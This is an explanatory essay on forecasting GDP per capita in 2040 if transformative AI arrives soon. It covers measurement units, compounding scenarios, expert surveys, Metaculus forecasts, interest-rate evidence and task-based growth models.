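# Forecasting GDP per capita in 2040 if transformative AI is near, and measuring output when money values break down

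## What a forecast of GDP per capita in 2040 says

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period, usually a year. GDP per capita is that value divided by the number of people. Economists use it as a rough measure of how rich a country is. Governments rely on projections of it, some covering decades, when they design pensions and taxes. For rich countries, those projections are usually close to one or two per cent growth a year.

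People who expect transformative AI soon give much more varied forecasts of GDP per capita in 2040. Some forecast a figure slightly above the trend, others fifty times today's level. Some of the spread is real disagreement about AI, and some arises because people have different prices, conditions or start dates in mind.

### Nominal, real and international dollars

Counting only final goods prevents double counting. Statisticians count the loaf a household buys but not the flour the baker bought, because the price of the loaf already includes the price of the flour.

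Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices. If an economy sells 100 loaves at $2 one year and 110 loaves at $2.20 the next, its nominal GDP rises 21%, from $200 to $242. Real GDP removes the change in prices. The second year's bread is worth $220 at the first year's prices, so real GDP rises 10%, the same as the number of loaves. When an economy has thousands of goods whose prices change at different rates, statisticians have to decide how much weight to give each one. They usually use a chain-weighted index, which updates the weights every year.

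A forecast of GDP per capita in 2040 in nominal dollars is also a forecast of inflation. In the third quarter of 2026, US nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% and real GDP at 4.3%, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Higher prices account for the difference. Nominal GDP per capita rose roughly a hundredfold, from $858 in 1929 (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Gross domestic product per capita*, 2026) to about $90,000 in 2025. But Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, put the average growth of US GDP per capita over the past 150 years at around 2% a year, and 96 years at that rate give only about a sevenfold increase.

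Comparing countries also requires converting their currencies to a common unit. Market exchange rates, the rates at which banks trade currencies, make poor countries look poorer than they are, because a haircut or a rented room costs far less in Delhi than in Chicago. Purchasing-power parities (PPPs) correct for this. WIFO's *GDP per capita at purchasing-power parity by economy* describes them as the relative price of the same basket of goods and services in different countries, with the United States as the base. The resulting unit is the international dollar. Gapminder's *GDP per capita in constant PPP dollars* explains that an international dollar buys in each country about what a US dollar buys in the United States.

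Real GDP per capita in the United States was $67,946 in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*. The world figure was $11,852 in 2024, the latest year in the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the World* (2025). Another year of growth at the 2024 rate would bring it to about $12,100 in 2025. Both series are in 2015 US dollars and are not adjusted for differences in living costs, as Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2026) documents. FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, still labels them 2010 dollars.

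World GDP per capita in 2024 was $13,631 in current dollars, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for World* (2026). In international dollars it is now roughly $25,600. A forecast of "$25,000 for the average human in 2040" therefore means that world output per person nearly doubles if the forecast is in current dollars, but stagnates if it is in international dollars.

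### A mean over people

GDP per capita is an arithmetic mean, so it doesn't show how income is distributed. If nine people in a group of ten each produce and earn $20,000 and the other produces and earns $820,000, their GDP per capita is $100,000, though nobody earns close to that amount. If AI multiplied output and nearly all the gain went to the owners of a few companies, GDP per capita could rise tenfold while the median person's income stayed the same.

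GDP per capita can mislead even about the total income that residents receive. Ireland's GDP per capita is well above that of the United States, largely because foreign multinationals book profits in Ireland. In 2015 Ireland's GDP was 143% of the income measure that its central bank devised to exclude such effects. The gap could be larger in a small country where a large AI company was legally based.

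GDP is also gross, meaning that statisticians do not subtract the wear and tear of equipment. This matters more when much of the equipment is computer chips that owners replace every few years, because more of each year's output then only replaces worn-out equipment. GDP per capita also divides output by the human population, which is an obvious choice only as long as humans do most of the work.

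### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, quantified this in a draft report on AI timelines, and the user nostramus quotes her reasoning in a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Gross world product, which is the GDP of all countries combined, grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Another tenfold acceleration from today's 2–3% would mean growth of 20–30% a year, and the world economy would more than double within four years.

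The top of that range is called explosive growth. In a separate report on whether such growth could happen by 2100, Open Philanthropy used the term for gross world product growing by more than 30% a year. For comparison, the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

A forecast can go wrong by confusing the two definitions. If a system counts as transformative only when it can bring about growth of 20–30%, then asking how fast the economy will grow after transformative AI is close to circular. Under the broader definition the question stays open, since AI could remake science, war and politics while measured output rose slowly. Cotra's definition also assumes that everyone uses the software wherever it would be profitable, which people tend to forget. Licensing rules,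 cautious managers or a shortage of chips could hold actual growth well below the potential rate for years.

### Fifteen years of compounding

Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in GDP per capita. The table starts from the 2025 figures above ($67,946 for the United States and about $12,100 for the world, both in 2015 dollars) and applies a constant per-capita growth rate for 15 years.

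| Growth per year | Multiple by 2040 | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 | $91,400 | $16,300 |
| 3.5% | 1.68 | $113,800 | $20,300 |
| 5% | 2.08 | $141,300 | $25,200 |
| 10% | 4.2 | $283,800 | $50,500 |
| 15% | 8.1 | $552,900 | $98,500 |
| 30% | 51 | $3.48 million | $619,000 |

World GDP per capita has tripled since 1960, as Liu and McKibbin note, so even the 10% row shows more growth in fifteen years than the world had in the past six decades.

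Answers like "fifty times" come from the last row, which requires 30% growth in every year from 2025 on. But 2026 has been an ordinary year. US real GDP per capita in the third quarter was 1.8% higher than a year earlier, according to the advance estimate in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026). If 30% growth began in January 2027, the multiple for 2040 would be about 40. A smaller error is to apply the 30% to output per person, when the definition of explosive growth concerns total output. If population grows by 1% a year, 30% growth in total output is a little under 29% per person, which lowers the multiple over fifteen years from 51 to 44.

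The forecast depends even more on when growth speeds up. Suppose growth in GDP per capita jumps overnight from 2% to 30% a year. If the jump comes at the end of 2028, three slow years and twelve fast ones put GDP per capita in 2040 at 1.02³ × 1.30¹² ≈ 25 times its 2025 level, or about $1.7 million in the US. If it comes at the end of 2037, there are twelve slow years and three fast ones, so the multiple is only 1.02¹² × 1.30³ ≈ 2.8, or about $190,000. Each year of delay divides the 2040 level by 1.30/1.02, or roughly 1.27.

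Both of these worlds have explosive growth, and the later one reaches $1.7 million in about 2048, eight years after the earlier one. In 2040, that lag makes a ninefold difference in GDP per capita. So someone who is sure that transformative AI will come in the mid-2030s, and who expects factories and power stations to take a few years to follow, can consistently forecast a figure for 2040 that is not far above trend.

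### Forecasts with and without a condition

A conditional forecast assumes that a stated scenario comes true, while an all-things-considered forecast weights every scenario by its probability, including uneventful and disastrous ones.

The same beliefs can produce forecasts of GDP per capita in 2040 that differ by a factor of almost four, depending on which figure is requested. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives early enough to matter by 2040. If it does, she expects US GDP per capita of $340,000, five times the 2025 level. If it does not, she expects $91,400, the figure in the 2% row of the table. Her forecast conditional on transformative AI being near is therefore $340,000. Her overall expectation is the weighted average of the two figures, 0.4 × $340,000 + 0.6 × $91,400, or about $191,000. Her median, the value that the outcome is as likely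 to exceed as to fall short of, is $91,400, because she gives the scenario with that figure more than half of the probability.

The mean and the median also respond differently to news. If the forecaster raises her probability of transformative AI from 49% to 51%, her mean rises only from $213,000 to $218,000, but her median jumps from $91,400 to $340,000. A real forecaster would have a spread of outcomes in each branch, which would make the change in the median more gradual. The mean is very sensitive to remote possibilities. If, in the 40% case, she moves five percentage points of probability from ordinary growth to the 30% row of the table, her mean nearly doubles, to about $360,000, while her median stays the same.

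A forecast for 2040 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its condition and the statistic it reports. For example, changing the condition from "if transformative AI is near" to "if it is near and goes well" implicitly excludes the wars and collapses that an all-things-considered forecast has to include.

### The baseline without transformative AI

Liu and McKibbin of the Australian National University collected long-term projections that banks, government agencies, international organisations and academics had published over roughly the past decade. Projected growth in world GDP per capita between 2025 and 2050 ranges from 1.04% to 2.72% a year and averages 1.87%. For the United States, the range is 0.89% to 2.1% and the average is 1.46%, a little below the 1.7% of the 2010s. The main reasons for the slowdown are ageing populations, slower technological progress, weaker investment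 and stagnating education.

At the average rates, GDP per capita would grow from its 2025 level to about $84,000 in the United States and about $16,000 worldwide by 2040. The lowest and highest rates give a range of $78,000 to $93,000 for the United States and $14,000 to $18,000 for the world. The world figures are rough because most of the studies use purchasing-power parities, which give more weight to poorer countries, and many of those countries are growing faster.

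The agreement about rich countries is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the studies use a production function, a formula that turns capital, labour and a level of technology into output. They take population from the United Nations and assume a rate at which technology or productivity advances in the leading country, usually the United States. Other countries then close part of the gap. PwC assumed that American productivity grows 1.5% a year, and Liu and McKibbin took 1.4% from the Congressional Budget Office. Long-run US growth is therefore close to an input. The studies are also not independent of one another. The US Energy Information Administration relies on Oxford Economics, and two of the larger models match their baselines to an OECD projection.

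Most of these projections also predate the recent advances in AI or leave them out. Liu and McKibbin, however, include a scenario in which AI raises US labour productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points in 2025 and by another 0.1 points each year until growth reaches 2.0%, where it stays until 2050. Average growth of US GDP per capita rises from 1.38% to 1.80%, which makes GDP per capita in 2040 roughly $5,000, or 6%, higher. They call the scenario an illustration of rapid productivity growth, but it only returns US growth to its historical average and is nowhere near transformative AI in the sense used here.

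Liu and McKibbin describe projections of this kind as "conservative with respect to major technological breakthroughs". They think such breakthroughs are likely before 2050, but leave them out because their nature is too uncertain to model. They also distinguish short-term forecasts, which people can check against outcomes, from long-term projections, which show what a scenario implies. A baseline of $84,000 is therefore also a conditional forecast, one that assumes nothing on the scale of transformative AI happens. The gap between it and a figure of $340,000 or $3 million does not by itself show that economists disagree about AI.

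Two questions remain about GDP per capita in 2040. The first is how large it will be, both if transformative AI is near and after accounting for the chance that it isn't. The second is whether the figure will still be meaningful, because real GDP is calculated from prices, and an economy many times richer than today's may have some goods that cost almost nothing and others that no one could buy in 2025 at any price.

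## What surveys and forecasting platforms predict

Most surveys and forecasting platforms ask for growth rates in 2030 or 2050, or for the state of the economy some years after an AI milestone. Converting the answers into GDP per capita in 2040 requires assumptions about the years in between. In 2015 dollars, US GDP per capita was about $68,000 in 2025. Under simple assumptions, forecasts that take every scenario into account put it at about $95,000 in 2040, and most forecasts that assume very capable AI put it between $100,000 and $145,000.

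### A survey of economists and AI experts

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected forecasts about the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (people who work at AI companies or on AI policy), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took respondents eight hours on average. They gave all-things-considered forecasts and forecasts conditional on three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030.

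In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days and outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal. Robots can help in any home or factory.

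All three scenarios describe capabilities, so respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would adopt them. A capability counts only if AI provides it as cheaply and reliably as a human does. The rapid scenario fits the condition "if transformative AI is near" fairly well, and it does not mention growth, so the forecasts are not circular.

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14%, the moderate scenario 47% and the slow scenario 39%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, AI experts 16% and the public 18%. The table shows the median forecasts of average annual growth in total US GDP over the five years up to 2030 and the five years up to 2050.

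| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid | 80% interval, 2050 rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' overall growth forecast is slightly optimistic by official standards. Eight of nine government and private forecasts for the late 2020s lie between 1.9% and 2.1% a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, reports that US GDP would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 under rapid progress, a quarter more than the $43.7 trillion that economists expect overall. Even so, the median economist expects AI that outperforms humans at most tasks to produce slower growth than the 4.06% a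 year the US averaged during the post-war boom, from 1951 to 1973. No group's median forecast is close to the 30% a year that counts as explosive growth.

A minority held views quite different from the medians. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave 10% or more as their best guess for 2050 under rapid progress.

Economists attributed their low forecasts mainly to slow adoption. They expected AI to take decades to raise productivity, as electrification, cars and personal computers had. They also pointed to shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations, trade wars and political instability. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one wrote. Some thought that a mass exit from the workforce or a catastrophe caused by AI could shrink GDP.

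These reasons explain the forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. A power station takes several years to build, and a company may take ten to reorganise around a new technology, but the rapid scenario leaves twenty years for both. If slow adoption were the main obstacle, growth should be much faster by 2050 than in 2030, as the delayed gains arrive. But the economists' median rises by only 0.2 percentage points, so they must also expect something more lasting to hold growth down, such as tasks that AI cannot do or that people do not want it to do.

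The Forecasting Research Institute also examined the fifth of respondents with the highest overall growth forecasts for 2030. Many of them expected scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything that might slow growth. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant indicator in a radically changed world. They were unsure whether economic activity in space would count as American, and some thought the United States might no longer exist.

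The survey's forecasts of household income are hard to reconcile with its forecasts of GDP. Under rapid progress, economists expect real median household income to rise 24%, from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050. Their growth forecasts imply that GDP per person more than doubles over roughly the same period. They expect workers' share of output to fall from 55% to 45%, but even after accounting for that fall, labour income per person would rise by about three quarters. Either economists also expect a drastic increase in inequality among workers, or they extrapolated the two historical series separately. AI experts expect faster growth than economists do but a lower median income, $95,000.

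### Where the forecasters disagree

People often assume that disagreement about AI and growth is disagreement about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the growth forecasts into parts. For growth Y and scenario S, the law of total variance states that

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' averages. Each splits again, into the uncertainty that individual forecasters express and the differences between one forecaster and another. For the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the shares are:

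| | Individual uncertainty | Differences between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists about how growth would change within a scenario accounts for 16.1%, and disagreement about the probability of each scenario accounts for only 0.3%, so two economists who agree completely about AI can still disagree about GDP. The figures for 2050 are similar.

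If two people picture the rapid scenario differently, one with excellent robots and the other with clumsy ones, the decomposition counts this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but found from the written explanations that most people who departed from the scenarios did so in the same direction, with faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They also capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate. The cap is sensible, but it cuts off the views that separate people who expect explosive growth from everyone else. The decomposition therefore describes disagreement among mainstream economists and is a poor guide to why they disagree with someone who expects 30% growth.

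### Two more polls of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys economists, computer scientists and people who work in AI companies and policy, along with superforecasters and the public. Its tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered economic growth, health, life satisfaction and the value of chatbots to their users. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than double their recent 2%. The median expert also sees a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. The forecast for emerging and developing economies is about 6%, not much higher than their growth in the 2000s, because some respondents expect AI and robots to bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

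An earlier wave of the panel, in February 2026, included a shortened version of the Karger survey. The median expert in that wave also expected growth of 5% in 2050 under rapid progress. This suggests that experts' views of the long-run effect were fairly stable between the two waves, although the February question was about the United States and the later one was about all advanced economies.

In late 2025, the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panels of prominent economists whether AI would substantially raise the growth of real income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, 4% of the US panel strongly agreed, 42% agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed, according to the center's *AI and Growth*. The European panel's answers were almost identical.

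The poll is hard to convert into a number because "substantial" is vague, but two European panellists gave figures in their Clark Center comments. Olivier Blanchard thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. Ricardo Reis expected 0.6 to 1.3 points, which he considered significant. For both of them, a large effect would still leave growth in the low single digits. On the Clark Center's US panel, James Stock said his answer was about national income, which includes corporate profits, and that he was less confident about even the direction of the effect on personal income. Chad Syverson expected substantial gains but thought statistics would probably understate them at first and overstate them later.

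### Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has questions closer to GDP per capita after transformative AI. Most are about the economy five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning roughly AI that can match humans across nearly all cognitive work. In October 2026, the median forecast for the first such system was November 2030, so "five years after AGI" means late 2035.

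Two older Metaculus questions concern much faster growth. *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) is about the gap between AGI and the first year in which world output exceeds every previous year's by 25%. *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) is about the chance of at least 30% growth in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. The table gives the latest available values.

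| Question | Median or probability | Middle half of the distribution | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World growth five years after AGI | 7.41% | 3.38–11.6% | 35 | October 2026 |
| World GDP per capita five years after AGI, biological humans only | $25,700 | $19,000–36,200 | 18 | October 2026 |
| The same, counting digital humans | $23,800 | $17,900–33,700 | 17 | October 2026 |
| Years from AGI to the first year of 25% growth | 4.2 | −1.5 to 15 | 63 | March 2025 |
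| A year of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI | 58% | – | 174 | November 2025 |

The 58% conflicts less with the economists' views than it seems to, because the question is easier to satisfy than it appears. One year of 30% growth is enough, and if growth is ordinary in the other years, that raises the final level by only about 27%. A rebound from a disaster would also count. If a war or pandemic cut world output by a third, 30% growth the next year would satisfy the question, even though the world would still be poorer than before. The 25% question excludes such rebounds because output has to exceed that of every earlier year.

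The forecasts of 7.41% growth and of a year of 25% growth about four years after AGI are compatible if "average annual growth" covers all five years after AGI, since four years at 3% and one at 25% average 7.1%. If the phrase means growth in the fifth year alone, the two medians are hard to reconcile, unless forecasters expect a single year of 25% growth and then a sharp slowdown.

The meaning of the $25,700 forecast for GDP per capita depends heavily on the unit. Metaculus forecasters expect a world population of about 8.8 billion five years after AGI, up from roughly 8.2 billion in 2025. That is growth of about 0.7% a year, so total GDP growth of 7.41% would be about 6.7% per person. If GDP per person grows by 2% a year until 2030 and by 6.7% a year for the next five years, world GDP per capita in 2035 would be about $18,000 in 2015 dollars, $21,000 in 2024 dollars or $39,000 in international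 dollars. The forecast is closest to the 2024-dollar figure. In international dollars, it would mean no growth in income per person for a decade, which hardly anyone who expects 7% growth would believe. Some forecasters may well have had different units in mind.

The questions about digital humans show how unreliable a median of so few forecasts can be. Counting digital humans adds people to the denominator, so for the same total output it can only lower GDP per capita. Yet in February 2025, the forecast with digital humans in one version of Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be world GDP per capita* (2024) was $31,400, from 14 forecasters, while the Metaculus forecast for biological humans alone was only $28,300, from 15 forecasters. In the October 2026 figures, the forecast with digital humans is the lower one, as it should be. Taken literally, those figures imply about 700 million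 digital humans by 2035. Metaculus forecasters give only a 4.5% chance that mind uploading will have happened by then, so most of these digital humans would have to be AI systems that count as persons for some reason other than being uploaded minds.

The forecasts have also drifted downwards while AI has improved. In June 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' 2024 question about average annual real world GDP growth five years after AGI was 9.45%, and forecasters gave a one-in-four chance of growth above 23%. By October 2026, they gave the same chance of growth above 11.6%. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the Metaculus forecast of GDP per capita for biological humans fell from $30,400 to $25,700. Perhaps forecasters noticed that impressive AI was having little effect on measured growth. But with only 18 to 35 forecasters, a few newcomers could also have moved the median.

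### Implied levels in 2040

The growth forecasts cover only some years, so estimating output in 2040 requires assumptions about the years between. For the Karger survey, we assume that growth stays at the 2030 rate from 2026 to 2029, then changes by an equal amount each year until it reaches the 2050 rate in 2045. Karger and colleagues interpolated in much the same way to obtain their 2050 totals. We also assume that the US population grows by 0.3% a year, which makes output per person about 4% lower after fifteen years than it would be with a constant population.

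For the economists' rapid-progress forecast, that gives four years of growth at 3.3% and eleven averaging 3.375%. Total output grows by a factor of 1.033⁴ × 1.03375¹¹ ≈ 1.64. Dividing by population growth of 1.003¹⁵ ≈ 1.046 gives a factor of 1.57, which raises GDP per capita from $67,946 to about $107,000.

The other sources need cruder assumptions:

- For the LEAP panel, growth rises in a straight line from 2% in 2025 to the forecast rate in 2050, and the United States grows like other advanced economies.
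- For Reis, the extra productivity growth goes straight into income per person, on top of the 1.46% that Liu and McKibbin found as the average of conventional projections, and lasts for all fifteen years.
- For Metaculus, AGI arrives at the end of 2030. Output per person grows by 2% a year before then and 6.7% a year afterwards, in the United States as in the world.

| Source and condition | Growth used | Multiple of 2025 | US GDP per capita in 2040 |
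|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues: economists, overall | 2.5% total | 1.38 | $94,000 |
| AI experts, overall | 2.5%, rising towards 3.0% | 1.41 | $96,000 |
| Economists, rapid | 3.3%, rising towards 3.5% | 1.57 | $107,000 |
| Superforecasters, rapid | 3.7%, rising towards 4.0% | 1.67 | $113,000 |
| AI experts, rapid | 3.7%, rising towards 5.3% | 1.76 | $119,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: LEAP experts, rapid | 2%, rising towards 5% | 1.48 | $101,000 |
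| The same, one-in-ten case | 2%, rising towards 10% | 1.86 | $127,000 |
| Clark Center: Reis | 2.06–2.76% per person | 1.36–1.50 | $92,000–102,000 |
| Metaculus: AGI at the end of 2030 | 2%, then 6.7% per person | 2.11 | $143,000 |

For the world as a whole, the Metaculus row implies about $25,600 per person in 2040, in 2015 dollars.

The economists' scenario forecasts are consistent with their overall forecast. Applying the same method to their slow and moderate forecasts gives $87,000 and $96,000. Weighting the three scenarios by their average probabilities gives $94,300, almost exactly the level that the overall forecast implies. Medians do not have to add up this way, so the match suggests that respondents considered the scenarios and the overall forecast together.

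The assumed growth path affects the LEAP figures more than the others. A forecast for 2050 alone doesn't specify how growth gets there. If growth jumped to 5% in 2031 and stayed there, GDP per capita in 2040 would be $117,000, compared with $101,000 if growth climbed slowly until 2050. A jump to 10% would give $186,000.

If growth matched the economists' 90th percentile in every year of the Karger survey's rapid scenario, GDP per capita would reach $154,000 in 2040. With the AI experts' 90th percentile, it would reach $186,000. These are more extreme than one-in-ten outcomes, since a forecaster who sees a one-in-ten chance of 7% growth in one five-year period does not necessarily expect it to persist through the others. Even so, both figures are less than three times the 2025 level.

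Different levels of GDP per capita are consistent with a yes on the Metaculus question about 30% growth. One such year among otherwise ordinary years would put US GDP per capita at about $116,000, if the United States shared fully in the growth. Ten ordinary years followed by five years of 30% annual growth in total output would raise it to almost $300,000. The 58% covers both outcomes, so it does not support a figure of "fifty times today's level", even for people who expect explosive growth at some point.

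### What interest rates imply

Some economists look at interest rates instead of surveys, because investors lose money if they misjudge the next thirty years and survey respondents don't. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if markets expected transformative AI soon. They found that these rates were low for loans of 30 to 50 years, and conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly wrong about it.

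Their reasoning rests on a standard equation:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If everyone expects this, interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of extinction also raises rates, because people who may not be alive later would rather spend now.

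Reversing the equation turns an interest rate into a growth forecast. A thirty-year real rate of 2.5%, for example, would imply growth of 1.5% a year and GDP per capita of about $85,000 in 2040, which is the conventional baseline.

Low long-term interest rates are good evidence that investors as a group do not think explosive growth from transformative AI is both near and more likely than not, but they are weak evidence against a smaller chance of it. At a real rate of 3%, a bond that pays one dollar in thirty years is worth about 41 cents today. If explosive growth begins in the mid-2030s, the bond's owner will be hundreds of times richer by the time it pays, and the dollar will be worth almost nothing to her. If investors give that outcome a probability p, the bond is worth about (1 − p) × 41 cents, and its yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/30. A probability of 50% raises the yield by 2.3 percentage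 points, which would be hard to miss, but a probability of 14% raises it by only half a point. Changes in government borrowing or in the demand for safe assets can easily move yields by that much.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects to the equation itself, because it treats all economic growth alike. Having more of the same goods makes an extra dollar less valuable, but new goods can make it more valuable. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040 might save for it, which would push interest rates down. The argument is somewhat convincing for medicine, but less so for cheaper versions of familiar goods.

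Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled households that compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives, because wealth will matter more afterwards. They accept lower productive returns on capital to get ahead, and interest rates diverge from the return on capital. The model supports the main claim of Chow and colleagues, since expectations of transformative AI also raise its interest rates well before any breakthrough. But it undermines using a given interest rate to forecast a specific growth rate, because part of the interest rate reflects competition for wealth.

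The argument from extinction is weaker than the argument from growth. A household that fears catastrophe will still have to repay its debts if the catastrophe doesn't come, so it may plan mainly for the future in which it survives. But if AI's gains go to a small group, most bondholders' consumption may hardly grow, even if GDP grows fast.

Share prices can suggest faster growth than interest rates do. When asked whether AI would substantially raise income growth, Pete Klenow of Stanford commented for the Clark Center that stock market investors seemed to think so. But high share prices are compatible with low interest rates if investors expect AI companies to earn large profits while the economy grows at a normal pace.

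### How far to trust the forecasts

Respondents to the Karger survey may have stayed too close to the historical data displayed prominently next to its questions, a possibility Karger and colleagues raise themselves. Superforecasters were the only group to name historical growth as the main basis of their forecasts. This is a good approach in most forecasting, as long-run US growth has been remarkably steady through electricity, cars and computers. It is less suited to a scenario in which AI can do most of what people do, because none of those technologies could. The similar results from the LEAP panel offer only limited reassurance, since its February wave used an abridged version of the same survey.

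Critics can also object that the rapid scenario is milder than the full automation that explosive growth requires. In that scenario, AI surpasses humans at most tasks but not all, and it only has to match human costs. If some essential tasks still need people, those people limit total output. This is a fair objection to treating the 2030 forecasts as predictions about full automation, but it is weaker for 2050. Anyone who accepts the rapid scenario for 2030 and still rules out full automation by 2050 has to believe that AI progress will nearly stop or that certain tasks will remain unautomated indefinitely. Few of the respondents' reasons that Karger and colleagues report address either possibility.

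The samples are small and partly self-selected. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 completed the survey and 121 met the criteria for inclusion. The economists who took part were younger and less widely cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Reweighting the economists by experience and region changed their growth forecasts little, and LEAP's February wave, with 231 experts, gave similar medians for growth in 2030. So a larger sample of the same kind would probably not change the economists' median much. The Metaculus questions about GDP per capita have no similar evidence to support them, and each has fewer than 20 forecasters.

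Incentives for accuracy are weak throughout. Karger and colleagues paid people for their time and gave prizes for the best explanations, but no one can score a forecast for 2050 until long after the forecasters have been paid.

The scenario probabilities are the most outdated part of the survey. In October 2025, as the survey was starting, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The projects differ from the software jobs in the Karger scenarios, and the index does not test robots, which the rapid scenario also requires. But four years before the scenarios' deadline, a 39% probability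 of slow progress looks much too high, and 14% for rapid progress looks too low. Forecasters were already moving in that direction in February 2026, when the median economist in the LEAP panel gave the rapid scenario 20%. This was double the median in the Karger sample, although the two panels differ in composition.

Economists' forecast for 2040 would change little if they only revised how likely they think rapid AI progress is. If they gave 50% to rapid progress, 40% to moderate and 10% to slow, and kept their growth forecasts for each scenario, the implied GDP per capita in 2040 would rise from about $94,000 to $101,000. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, it would rise only to $107,000. To forecast several times today's level, they would have to raise their estimates of how much growth such AI can produce.

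## What growth models imply for 2040

Growth models put US GDP per capita in 2040 at about $90,000 to well over $300,000, in 2015 dollars. The modellers disagree about how many tasks AI will take over, how far abundant output from one task can make up for scarce output from another, and how quickly people can build machines.

### Adding up the cost savings

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, gives the lowest estimate. It uses Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes in a competitive economy. Under this theorem, AI raises total factor productivity (TFP), the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields, by the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving. If a task accounts for 1% of all costs in the economy and AI makes it 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%.

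Acemoglu estimated that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. He put the saving in labour costs at 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of a task, so the total saving is about 15%. Multiplying everything gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.55 ≈ 0.007.

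TFP is therefore about 0.7% higher after ten years, a gain of 0.07 percentage points a year.

The multiplication is still sound, but its inputs are out of date. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27% is the average of two experiments with early AI assistants, one on writing and one on customer support. In both experiments, a person did the job with some help from the AI. An AI agent that completes the whole task saves much more on tasks where it is reliable.

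Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) used the same rule with newer inputs in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper written for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI can help with 14% of the economy's tasks, and that people use it about a tenth of the time when those tasks come up. With a saving of around 30% per use, they estimate that AI has so far raised TFP by roughly 0.3%, too little to stand out in growth statistics. They then set out three scenarios for 2030.

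| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of occasions on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving each time | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Approximate gain in TFP | 0.7% | 3% | 14% |
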